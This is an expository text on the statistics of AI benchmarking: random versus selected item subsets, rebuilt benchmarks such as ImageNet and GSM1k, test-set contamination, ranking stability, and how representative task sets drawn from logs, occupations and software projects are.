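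The mean absolute error is never smaller than the size of the common shift, because an average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. The chance of a large shift is therefore a lower limit on the chance of a large error. In the example, a 5-point shift is 1.85 standard deviations from zero, so at least 6% of random subsets will have a mean absolute error above 5 points. Most random subsets are fine, but an evaluator who draws a bad one won't be able to tell by looking at it.

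The error that two models share largely cancels in the gap between their scores. The remaining error has a standard deviation of $c(k)\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, or 4.7 points in the example. For an 80% chance of ranking the models correctly, the true gap must be 0.84 times this standard deviation, or about 3.9 points. This is close to the 4.4 points that Yauney and colleagues measured for 100 random items from MMLU-Pro.

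The calculation also gives a rough estimate for current leaders. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond. If their results also have a correlation of about 0.4, a random subset of 100 questions would reverse their order or show a tie about one time in five.

### Choosing the best of many random subsets

Ling and colleagues designed a method called BestRand to avoid the unlucky draws. It uses a few source models, which they call probes, to check each candidate subset. With their standard settings, choosing 100 items from a benchmark of 1,000 works like this:

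1. Draw a pool of 400 items at random, four times as many as the subset needs.
2. Run five probe models on the pool and record each probe's average score.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of 100 items from the pool, and calculate the five probes' averages on each.
4. Keep the subset whose five averages are closest to those on the pool, measured by the sum of squared differences.

A new model then attempts only these 100 items, and its unweighted average score on them is the estimate. The 128 candidates need no extra runs because the probes' results are already recorded.

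The matching resembles Gini and Galvani's choice of Italian districts, which failed to represent the country on characteristics they had not used as controls. BestRand has better controls, because other models' results on the items are much more closely related to a new model's score than a birth rate is to income. It also picks from random candidate subsets, so if a new model has little in common with the probes, the chosen subset should do about as well for it as an ordinary random draw.

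The matching can help more when the probes predict item difficulty better. If a linear formula based on the probes' results explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in difficulty, perfect matching would reduce the common shift from $s$ to $s\sqrt{1-R^2}$. With an $R^2$ of 0.75, the shift of 2.7 points would fall by half.

The researchers tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks, with five source models for every method that needed them. The table gives their results for the 44 text benchmarks. ZipBench, a method for cases with few source models, creates artificial ones by majority vote among the real ones, then fits item response curves and clusters the items. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' positions in the two rankings.

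| Method | Error, 2% of items kept | Error, 10% kept | Error, 50% kept | Rank correlation, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.37 points | 3.17 points | 1.05 points | 0.903 |
| BestRand | 6.27 points | 2.67 points | 0.85 points | 0.904 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 points | 3.03 points | 1.10 points | 0.890 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 points | 3.26 points | 1.45 points | 0.883 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 points | 6.78 points | 4.72 points | 0.791 |

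With 10% of the items, BestRand estimated scores with 16% less error than random sampling. It ranked the models hardly any better, as expected from a method that mainly removes an error common to all of them. The formula also explains why the error in the scores did not fall further. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the common shift makes up 40% of the variance in each model's error, so removing it completely would reduce the typical error by only 23%, to √0.6 of its former size.

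BestRand's average improvement understates its benefit to someone who draws a subset only once. Ling and colleagues also counted how often each method's error was as large as those of the worst 30% of random subsets, and how often it exceeded the random average. BestRand halved these risks compared with random sampling, ZipBench and tinyBenchmarks.

### Why Anchor Points did well in one study and badly in another

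In the tests by Yauney and colleagues, Anchor Points ranked models best at small subset sizes but had by far the largest errors of the five methods in the table above. One reason is that it selects items by correlation, which ignores difficulty. If three source models answer one item correctly with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the two items correlate perfectly. Anchor Points may then use the easier item to represent the harder one, which would rank the three models correctly but overstate each model's score on the harder item by 50 percentage points.

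Yauney and colleagues found that with 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random sampling but could order two models separated by a smaller gap.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Anchor Points also ranked models worse than random sampling in the study by Ling and colleagues. The number of source models probably accounts for much of the rest, since Yauney's team had 300 and Ling's had five. On a benchmark with right-or-wrong scoring, five models can produce only 32 patterns of results on an item, so a method that needs 100 clusters must arbitrarily split many groups of items with identical results. It also can't calculate a correlation for an item that all five models solved or all five failed.

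Subset size also matters, even with 300 source models. When Yauney's team chose 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points needed the largest gap of any method. Of its 1,000 clusters, 47% contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half of the benchmark. Half of a model's score therefore depended on about 100 results. The clusters in tinyBenchmarks were much more even, with 21% of the items in the largest tenth. Anchor Points is therefore best suited to choosing a very small subset, using many source models, when the user only wants to know which of two models is better.

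### Is random choice enough?

The findings of Yauney's and Zhang's teams suggest an argument for choosing items at random rather than selecting them carefully, though later work has challenged each step. The argument is that a random subset gives the right score on average, and that once it is large enough to separate similar models, other ways of choosing items do no better. Any remaining gain comes from regression, which also works on a random subset. Methods that learn from source models fail on stronger models, the ones people most want to test. On this view, an evaluator should draw items at random, and draw more of them if the result is too imprecise.

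A random subset gives the right scores on average across many draws, but this is a weak guarantee when someone draws one subset and uses it for years. If that subset shifted all models' scores in the same direction, the shift would persist in every score from it, including scores that readers compare with results on the full benchmark. BestRand reduces this risk and is nearly as simple as a random draw, so it is better described as an improvement on random choice than as an alternative to it.

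The claim that selection stops helping at about 250 items is based on tests in which Yauney's team used weighted or plain averages and no regression. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) kept the subsets that Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks choose but replaced the weighted averages with a regression that also includes pairs of items. Whether a model solves both items in a pair may reveal more about it than the two results do separately. The regression improved both methods' estimates of model scores and rankings.

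They then asked whether the choice of items still matters when every subset gets the benefit of regression. Their selection method is *minimum redundancy maximum relevance*. It builds the subset one item at a time, starting with the item whose results reveal most about the source models' full scores. After that, it always adds the item $i$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{I(x_i, y)}{\text{average of } I(x_i, x_j) \text{ over the items } j \text{ already chosen}}$$

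where $y$ is the full score and $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. An item scores well if it predicts the full score and does not repeat what the chosen items already reveal. In practice, the method favours items of medium difficulty.

Bowyer and colleagues tried this on 13 sets of results with right-or-wrong scoring. With 30 or 50 source models, their subsets gave smaller errors and better rankings than random subsets with regression, and beat the best of 10,000 random subsets. This is good evidence against the view that selection hardly matters. With 15 source models, however, tinyBenchmarks had smaller errors in the score. On summarisation tasks with graded scores, the new method did not consistently beat the search through random subsets. The gain from regression also shrank when there were few source models relative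 to the number of items in the subset.

Bowyer and colleagues largely agree with Zhang's team about stronger models. The Bowyer team's predictions are too high for the weakest models and too low for the best, and they advise against using the subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. In their test on stronger models, the corrected predictions did best. They recommend their method for uses such as following a model through training, where the new models resemble the old ones.

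BestRand seems to avoid this problem because it uses the probes only to reject unlucky subsets, never to predict a score. With weaker models as probes, stronger ones under test, and 20% of the items kept, its error was 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random sampling and 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks. With older models as probes and newer ones under test, the errors were 1.73, 2.01 and 2.27 points. The failures of regression therefore don't imply that all selection methods fail.

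In Zhang and colleagues' results for models similar to the source models, regression on 50 random items had an average error of 2.9 points, while the plain average of 100 random items had an average error of 3.3. These results don't support their claim that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even for such models. An evaluator who already has the source models' results would need fewer than half as many runs with regression to reach the same error.

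The comparison with BestRand is closer. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the formula for $c(k)$ implies that about 135 random items would be as accurate as 100 chosen by BestRand, if BestRand reduces the error by the same 16% as on the text benchmarks. Choosing those 100 items requires 2,000 probe runs, unless the probes' results are already available, and saves 35 runs for each new model. The savings would make up for the probe runs after about 57 models. A public leaderboard or a laboratory that tests hundreds of training stages would easily reach that number, but someone comparing three models would do better to draw the extra 35 random items.

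## Whether a rebuilt benchmark gives the same result

When researchers test small subsets of a benchmark, they treat the full benchmark's score as correct. They can test the benchmark itself by following its written procedure again to collect new items, then running the same models on them. If the procedure fully determined what the score estimates, the old and new scores would differ only by chance. This is a stricter test than splitting one benchmark in half, because both halves share every unwritten decision made in building the original.

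In the best-known rebuilds, many or all of the models scored lower on the new items. The drop has four possible explanations. The new sample may happen to be hard. The second sampling policy may differ from the first, even if the researchers followed the original instructions closely. The models may have memorised old items from their training data. Developers may also have tuned their models to the old set, for example by keeping whichever version scored best on it.

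Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap between the two scores into three parts:

$$a_{\text{old items}} - a_{\text{new items}} = (a_{\text{old items}} - a_{\text{old policy}}) + (a_{\text{old policy}} - a_{\text{new policy}}) + (a_{\text{new policy}} - a_{\text{new items}})$$

Here $a_{\text{old items}}$ and $a_{\text{new items}}$ are a model's accuracy on the two sets, and the other two terms are its average accuracy on all the items each policy could have produced. Memorisation and tuning increase the first bracket, a policy that yields harder items increases the second, and an unlucky new sample increases the third.

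A test of one model gives only the total. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need results from several models, or information about the items and the training data.

| Explanation | Models that score lower on the new items | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Any, but within the margin of error | The gap tends to disappear as the new set grows |
| Changed policy | Most, including models older than the benchmark | Fresh ratings of both sets differ |
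| Memorised items | Those that saw the old items in training | The training data contain the items, or the model gives their exact wording an unusually high probability |
| Tuning to the old set | Those whose developers tested on it most | The gap grows from earlier models to later ones |

The clearest evidence would come from a reserve, a random half of the original items kept hidden for several years. The policy would be the same for both halves, so the second bracket would be zero. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for the two benchmarks they wanted to test, so they had to collect new items.

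### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The two benchmarks test image classifiers, which choose a label for a picture. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had been competing on both for almost ten years.

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection the original came from, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper on this part of the work, lists each keyword's share, such as 0.94% of the new set and 0.92% of the old for "stealth bomber". Two of the researchers, both graduate students, did the job of the original student labellers.

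*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The new ImageNet images came from the photo site Flickr and dated from about the same years as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image.

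Every model did worse on the new images. The table shows some of them, with their ranks among all the models tested.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
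| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The order of the models hardly changed, and the swaps at the top of the ImageNet ranking were between models that scored almost the same. The models' scores fell by 11 to 14 points, which chance can't explain, because the 95% margin with 10,000 images is at most about 1 point. Memorisation of the original test images is also unlikely to explain the drop, because the models learned from separate training images.

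Recht and colleagues conclude that tuning to the old test images, the explanation most people expected, probably didn't cause the drop in scores. Tuning should have made later models' scores drop more, because their developers had years of earlier results on the same images to build on. But each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues can't exclude a form of tuning that lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

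They also infer that better models are more robust to the change. This doesn't follow from the slopes alone, as a simple model in their own paper helps to show. Each classifier has a skill $s$, and the images have difficulties that follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier's accuracy is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. Converting the CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table back into positions gives a drop of about 0.45 for both models. A single increase in difficulty can therefore produce a drop of 2.9 points for a model near 100% and 12.5 points for a weaker one, without any difference in robustness.

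The remaining explanation is a changed policy, and Recht and colleagues found strong evidence for this on ImageNet. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, each with a different rule for *selection frequency*, the share of workers who selected an image as an example of its class.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old set |
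|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets, so each was a defensible version of ImageNet. Yet the choice of rule changed the average score by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst neural networks that came after AlexNet. In the formula above, a stricter rule lowers $\mu$.

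The results in the earlier table come from the matched set, which was meant to be the closest copy. Its average selection frequency was slightly higher than the 0.71 workers gave the old images, so if anything it should have been slightly easier. It was much harder, and another team later explained why.

### How noisy matching made the new images harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the small number of workers per image. The bias arises in four steps:

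1. Every image has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate.
2. The old images had already passed a filter for agreement when the original team built ImageNet, but the Flickr candidates had not. True frequencies are therefore generally lower among the candidates.
3. Suppose an old image and a candidate both have an estimate of 0.75. The candidate probably got there by luck, since most candidates have lower true frequencies. The old image more likely had bad luck.
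4. Matching the estimates therefore pairs old images with candidates that are harder to recognise.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to having two piles of coins, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads, and flipping every coin ten times. A few fair coins will also land heads all ten times. Anyone who matches the piles on those flips will treat these fair coins as rigged, and only new flips can reveal the mistake.

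The invented population shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an evaluator wants to rebuild that population from a pool of new tasks that are 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard. Reviewers label the difficulty of every old and new task. They are right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to choose either wrong level. They label 52% of the old tasks easy, 31% medium and 17% hard, so the evaluator draws new tasks whose labels match those shares exactly.

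The labels now match perfectly, but the new set is really about 37% easy, 32% medium and 31% hard. The supply of hard tasks is much larger, so many of the tasks labelled easy are actually hard. The usual model's expected score falls from 70% to 53%. Rechecking the same labels would not reveal the difference, but new reviewers would label only 36% of the new set easy.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again, showing both sets of images to 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set, which had appeared to be 2 points ahead, was now 4.5 points behind. All the frequencies were higher than in the first study, probably because the team screened its workers more carefully. The bias also appeared in the first study's data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of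 ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause.

They then estimated how the classifiers would have done if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker estimates reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Estimates from 40 workers are still noisy, so this figure is too high. A standard correction for small samples reduced it to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. About 8 points of the original drop therefore came from the matching.

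The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some workers are stricter than others, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. The old images were also approved by two groups of workers, years apart, who may have understood the classes differently, while only one group approved the new images. Tuning may explain some of the gap too. After the correction, each extra point on the old set came with 1.01 points on the new one (±0.09), so there is still no sign that later models had larger drops in accuracy.

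### A fresh set of school mathematics problems

Memorisation is a much more plausible explanation for language models, which learn from text collected across the internet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by rebuilding GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021. They called the new set GSM1k.

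Human writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and, without using language models, wrote new ones that took about the same number of steps to solve. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks. The researchers discarded another 170 to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8k, because language models have more trouble with large numbers. They kept the remaining 1,205 problems private when they published their results.

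The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop.

Chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops. For a model that solves about 70% of the problems, the standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points, so an 8-point drop is more than four standard errors. A 3-point drop in a single model would be weak evidence of a real difference.

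The researchers ran three checks for a change in how problems were selected between GSM8k and the new set. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

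These checks are reassuring but not conclusive. Recht and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images hardest for classifiers were not noticeably harder for people, so a test on people can miss a change that affects models. Testing the two older language models was the right kind of check, but they were probably too weak at mathematics for it to reveal much.

A shift toward harder problems can lower some models' scores much more than others', so the leading models' steady results don't rule out a change in how tasks were selected. On the rebuilt version of the invented population, model A falls by 17 points, while model C, which solves 70% of hard tasks, falls only from 73% to 69%. An observer might accuse A's developers of training on the test, when only the mix of tasks changed. Matching the steps and answer sizes makes a different mix less likely for GSM1k, though it can't exclude differences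 that nobody measured.

The evidence for memorisation is more direct. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text from its training data, so Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model gave the GSM8k test problems, adjusted for their length. Models that gave higher probabilities also tended to have larger drops in score on the rebuilt benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.36 according to the paper's main text, although the abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation. This suggests that memorisation partly caused the drops.

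Several models don't fit the pattern. The Llemma models gave the old problems high probabilities, and their public training data contain a few of those problems, but their scores barely dropped. A version of Mistral trained to reason step by step had one of the largest drops, though it gave the old problems fairly low probabilities. The researchers suspect that its training rewarded the right reasoning for GSM8k problems without including the problems themselves. They also think that other developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used its scores to decide which version of a model to release. The probability measure would not detect these forms of tuning.

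A model whose score doesn't drop on the new problems may still have seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaked problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues think that a sufficiently strong model learns to solve new problems of this kind even if it has seen the old ones.

### Tuning that new items don't reveal

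Some tuning helps a model on new items as much as on old ones. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose a model's training text. Developers convert benchmark examples and a sample of documents into embeddings, score each document by its similarity to the examples, and train a classifier to score billions more. They then train the model on the best-scoring documents. The model may never see a test item, but it learns from a lot of similar text, so it would probably do just as well on a rebuilt benchmark.

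Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on the test task from training on leaked test items. They don't consider it malpractice, but it distorts comparisons because a weaker model that was trained more on the task can outscore a stronger one that was trained less on it. They propose training all the models on the same task data before testing them.

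*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies this idea without separate training data, by using reinforcement learning at test time. Before this training, models ranked differently on GSM8k than on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. Afterwards, the two rankings were much closer. The rankings on GSM8k and GSM-plus-mini, a set of altered GSM8k problems, agreed both before and after.

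Sampling policy can't fully explain the disagreement with MathQA, because the rankings came to agree after extra training, which changed the models but not how the problems were chosen. Chance might reorder models with similar scores, but extra training wouldn't be expected to bring their rankings back into agreement. If some models had memorised GSM8k answers, they would probably have kept that advantage. Unequal practice therefore seems the best explanation, although the training could also have produced a new ranking, for example by helping the larger models most on both benchmarks. The agreement on GSM-plus-mini is weaker evidence that rankings last, because practice on GSM8k also prepares a model for altered versions of it.

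### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is the ranking of the models, not their scores. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that rankings replicate "to a surprising degree" and that scores don't, even between similar datasets. If he is right, researchers can still use benchmarks to show that a new algorithm beats the previous best, which Freiesleben and Zezulka observe is largely how they justify new algorithms.

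Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset, ImageNot, that was meant to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. They took images from a web crawl and chose them only by how similar the surrounding captions were to the class, so many labels are wrong. They then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on these images. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount.

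The bell-curve model from the ImageNet study shows why this can happen. If one skill determines how well an AI model does on every item, new items with a different mean or spread of difficulty will change all the scores but not the order of the models. The order can change if the models have different strengths. In the invented population, models B and C have the same true score, but C is 13 points ahead on the rebuilt set because it is much better at hard tasks.

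ImageNot's result also depends on equal preparation, because every design learned from the same images. The order of the designs carried over, but this doesn't show that the order of finished models with different training data would. Vision-language models, which match images with text, learn from various collections of web data, and their rankings are less stable. *LOVM* (2023) used these models' ranking on ImageNet to predict their ranking on other datasets. That gave the same prediction for every dataset and clearly missed changes in the actual order. Hardt accepts this limit for language models and recommends the same remedy as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. But a customer who will use a model as it is needs a different comparison, one that shows which model is better now, including any advantage from practice.

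Rankings are also less reliable among the best models, which are usually the ones people want to compare. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) tested models on the original images with new, more careful labels. Accuracy on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well among the weaker half of the models, but less well among the stronger half. Theoretical work described in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* proves that noisy labels need not spoil a benchmark. This is plausible if wrong labels lower every model's accuracy by about the same amount. But when the best models make few real mistakes, their order may depend on how often they happen to agree with the wrong labels.

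Hardt also acknowledges that adding a weak model can change the order at the top of a ranking that combines several tasks. Suppose a benchmark counts how many rivals each model beats on each task. Model X beats Y on one task and Y beats X on another, so they are tied. Then a weak model is added that loses to both on the first task, but beats X and loses to Y on the second. Y now has three wins and X has two, although neither model has changed. A plain average of scores avoids this problem because a model's average doesn't depend on which other models are tested.

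Models' error rates can change on a rebuilt benchmark even if their ranking doesn't. PNASNet was among the best three on both versions of ImageNet, but it mislabelled 17% of the old images and 28% of the new ones. Someone who wants to use it to sort photographs without supervision needs to know which error rate to expect.

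## Choosing tasks to represent general ability or real work

Recht and colleagues could build a new ImageNet test set because the original makers had described where they found the pictures and how they chose them. The terms "general ability" and "real work" don't specify where to find tasks or how to choose them. Two teams trying to sample everything an office worker does would first have to decide which tasks to list, and they would probably list different ones.

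### The argument that no benchmark is general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no finite benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper's main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding.

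In the terms of sampling theory, the argument has four steps:

1. A claim about general ability concerns a population of all the tasks that require the ability.
2. To represent this population, evaluators have to choose tasks systematically, using either a list of the population or a theory of the ability.
3. Nobody has such a list for vision or language in general, and the makers of these benchmarks did not work from a theory.
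4. They therefore chose what was easily available, and a score on those tasks supports conclusions about those tasks only.

There is strong evidence about how the benchmarks were built. GLUE's developers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then rejected many of them, mainly for practical reasons such as licensing problems, complicated formats and too little room for models to improve. The eight or nine remaining tasks did not systematically cover the skills needed to understand a language. ImageNet's developers took its categories from 12 branches of WordNet. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Raji and colleagues describe such collections as "samples of convenience", and the later review by Bean and colleagues suggests that convenience sampling is still common.

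This doesn't show that nobody could do better. A benchmark could be representative despite its finite size, because the precision of a random sample hardly depends on the size of the population. Grover's museum could represent the world quite well if the curators had drawn its objects at random from a complete catalogue. They have no such catalogue, so the argument depends on the claim that none exists.

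That claim is more convincing for some abilities than for others. Raji and colleagues themselves point out that knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, while knowledge of the world is open-ended. An evaluator could plausibly list the constructions of English grammar and sample from them, but not the facts a reader might need to understand a newspaper.

Instead of a complete list of the tasks in a population, an evaluator could use a rule that can produce any of them with a known probability. The three obvious sources of a list or a rule are records of what people use AI for, catalogues of occupations, and programs that generate tasks. Raji and colleagues reject attempts to repair general benchmarks by expanding them. They are right if designers choose the new tasks in the same way as the old ones. But Raji and colleagues also recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks,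 and an evaluator who defines a population is partly following that advice, because the resulting score applies only to that population.

### Records of use

A company can log every request that its staff send to a model and draw a random sample from the log. The log is a real sampling frame, and how often each kind of request appears in it gives the target distribution.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. If the researchers delegated more monitoring and less coding, the overall figure would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

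The log leaves out the work that people don't hand over, and they decide what to hand over based on what they think the model can do. Suppose a company's staff give the usual model from the invented population all the easy and medium tasks but keep the hard ones. The success rate in the log will be about 77%, though the model's true score is 70%. The company then buys a better model, which solves easy, medium and hard tasks with probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3. The staff leave the easy tasks to the old model, which is cheaper, and give the new one all the medium and hard tasks. The new model's success rate in the log is 60%, so it appears to be 17 points worse than the old one even though it is better at every kind of task.

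Sampling from all the company's work, including the work that people keep for themselves, would solve this problem. But a record of all that work is much harder to collect than a log of requests, and it would still describe only one company.

### Catalogues of occupations

Evaluators can use government lists of occupations to define a population of tasks that doesn't depend on what people currently delegate. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes OpenAI's GDPval, which takes this approach, as covering most of the work activities of 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the economy. When Mercor runs the benchmark on new models, it drops seven of the 220 tasks because marking them would involve judging video or archive files. The difficulty of marking has therefore changed the frame slightly. It changed the frame much more for the two laboratories that sampled only tasks a program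 could mark.

A catalogue of occupations shows which ones a benchmark leaves out and how thinly it covers the rest. GDPval has an average of five tasks per occupation. If a model's true pass rate in an occupation were 70%, its score on five tasks would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The benchmark can give a reasonable average over all 44 occupations, but it can't show which occupations the model does well in.

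In October 2026, Mercor mapped 29 benchmarks onto 923 US occupations. It found enough items for at least one task in only 208 occupations, or 23%. This count is generous, because an occupation would qualify even if the benchmarks tested only its paperwork. But Mercor sells AI training data and describes its business as connecting experts in hundreds of professional fields to AI laboratories, so it benefits if laboratories believe that large parts of the economy are untested. An independent mapping would be stronger evidence, although GDPval covers only 44 occupations, which also suggests that coverage is narrow.

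Even with a complete catalogue of tasks, someone must still decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose people take just under 7 minutes (a ninth of an hour) for each easy task in the invented population, one hour for each medium task and nine hours for each hard one. The 10,000 tasks then represent about 12,700 hours of work: 670 on easy tasks, 3,000 on medium ones and 9,000 on hard ones. The usual model solves 70% of the tasks, but these account for only 3,000 hours, or 24% of the working time. Both figures are correct, but the first counts every task equally and the second weights tasks by the time they take. A manager who reads "the model can do 70% of the work" might expect it to save about three times as many hours as it would.

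Experts also have to turn a catalogue entry such as "prepare financial reports" into a specific test item. They will tend to choose a report that is self-contained, has all its source files and can be marked without a long discussion. Convenience can therefore affect the choice of tasks within each occupation, even if the evaluator chose the occupations systematically.

### Programs that generate tasks

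If a computer program generates the tasks at random, the evaluator knows the population of tasks exactly. The templates that Enevoldsen and colleagues used for school mathematics are a small example. The evaluator can produce as many new items as needed, and developers can't prepare for the test by memorising a fixed set of answers. But the population contains only the kinds of task that the programmer built in, so a generator of arithmetic problems will never produce a question about a lease.

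In theory, a generator could be far broader. The *universal distribution*, an idea from the theory of computation, covers every task that a computer program can specify. If $\ell_i$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies task $i$, the task's weight is

$$p_i \propto 2^{-\ell_i}$$

so each additional bit halves the weight. No task that a program can specify has a weight of zero. This answers the objection that "everything" has no list more directly than any record or catalogue can.

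Weighting tasks by the length of their shortest programs has serious drawbacks. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so evaluators can only approximate the weights. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Suppose the shortest programs for an easy, a medium and a hard task have 10, 11 and 12 bits in one language. The weights are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and the usual model scores 67%. In a language where the lengths are reversed, it scores 33%. Such differences are limited because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other, but a translator of only 20 bits would still allow a task's weight to change by a factor of about a million.

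The third drawback, which matters most for anyone interested in real work, is that the universal distribution favours tasks with short descriptions, such as simple number patterns. A bookkeeper's task may depend on a country's tax law and ten years of a client's letters, so the shortest program describing it would be very long and its weight practically zero. A sample of any realistic size would almost certainly omit it. The universal distribution therefore defines one kind of general ability, but someone who disagrees with its weights has no reason to accept the score.

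### Tasks taken from software projects

Software projects keep unusually good records of work, and benchmarks in the SWE-bench family use these records to build tasks. Each task comes from a change that programmers once made to a project. The evaluator gives the model the code from before the change and a description of what the change should do. The model then edits the code, and it succeeds if its version passes the tests for the new behaviour and doesn't break anything that worked before.

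All tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in Python. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, SWE-Bench Pro, its harder successor, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Both benchmarks are limited to changes that automated tests can check, so they can't include other parts of a programmer's work, such as deciding what to build or reviewing a colleague's design.

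OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 because models had increasingly seen material from SWE-bench Verified before being tested on it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken.

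An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, based on the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code for each task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task, which identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

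The faults were of four main kinds:

- Some tests were too strict and required details of the solution that the description did not mention.
- Some descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced.
- Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.
- Some descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

These faults come from the source of the tasks. A change to a public project often results from a long discussion between the person who proposes it and the people who maintain the code. The written description may omit what they agreed, and the tests only need to check the solution they adopted. The record was good enough for them, but it doesn't contain everything a newcomer would need.

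The share of broken tasks may be higher than either figure, because the reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those are broken, the total would rise by about 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points. OpenAI could have checked this by giving the engineers a random sample of the 445. If the engineers had found no faults in 100 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of broken tasks in that group would have been about 3%.

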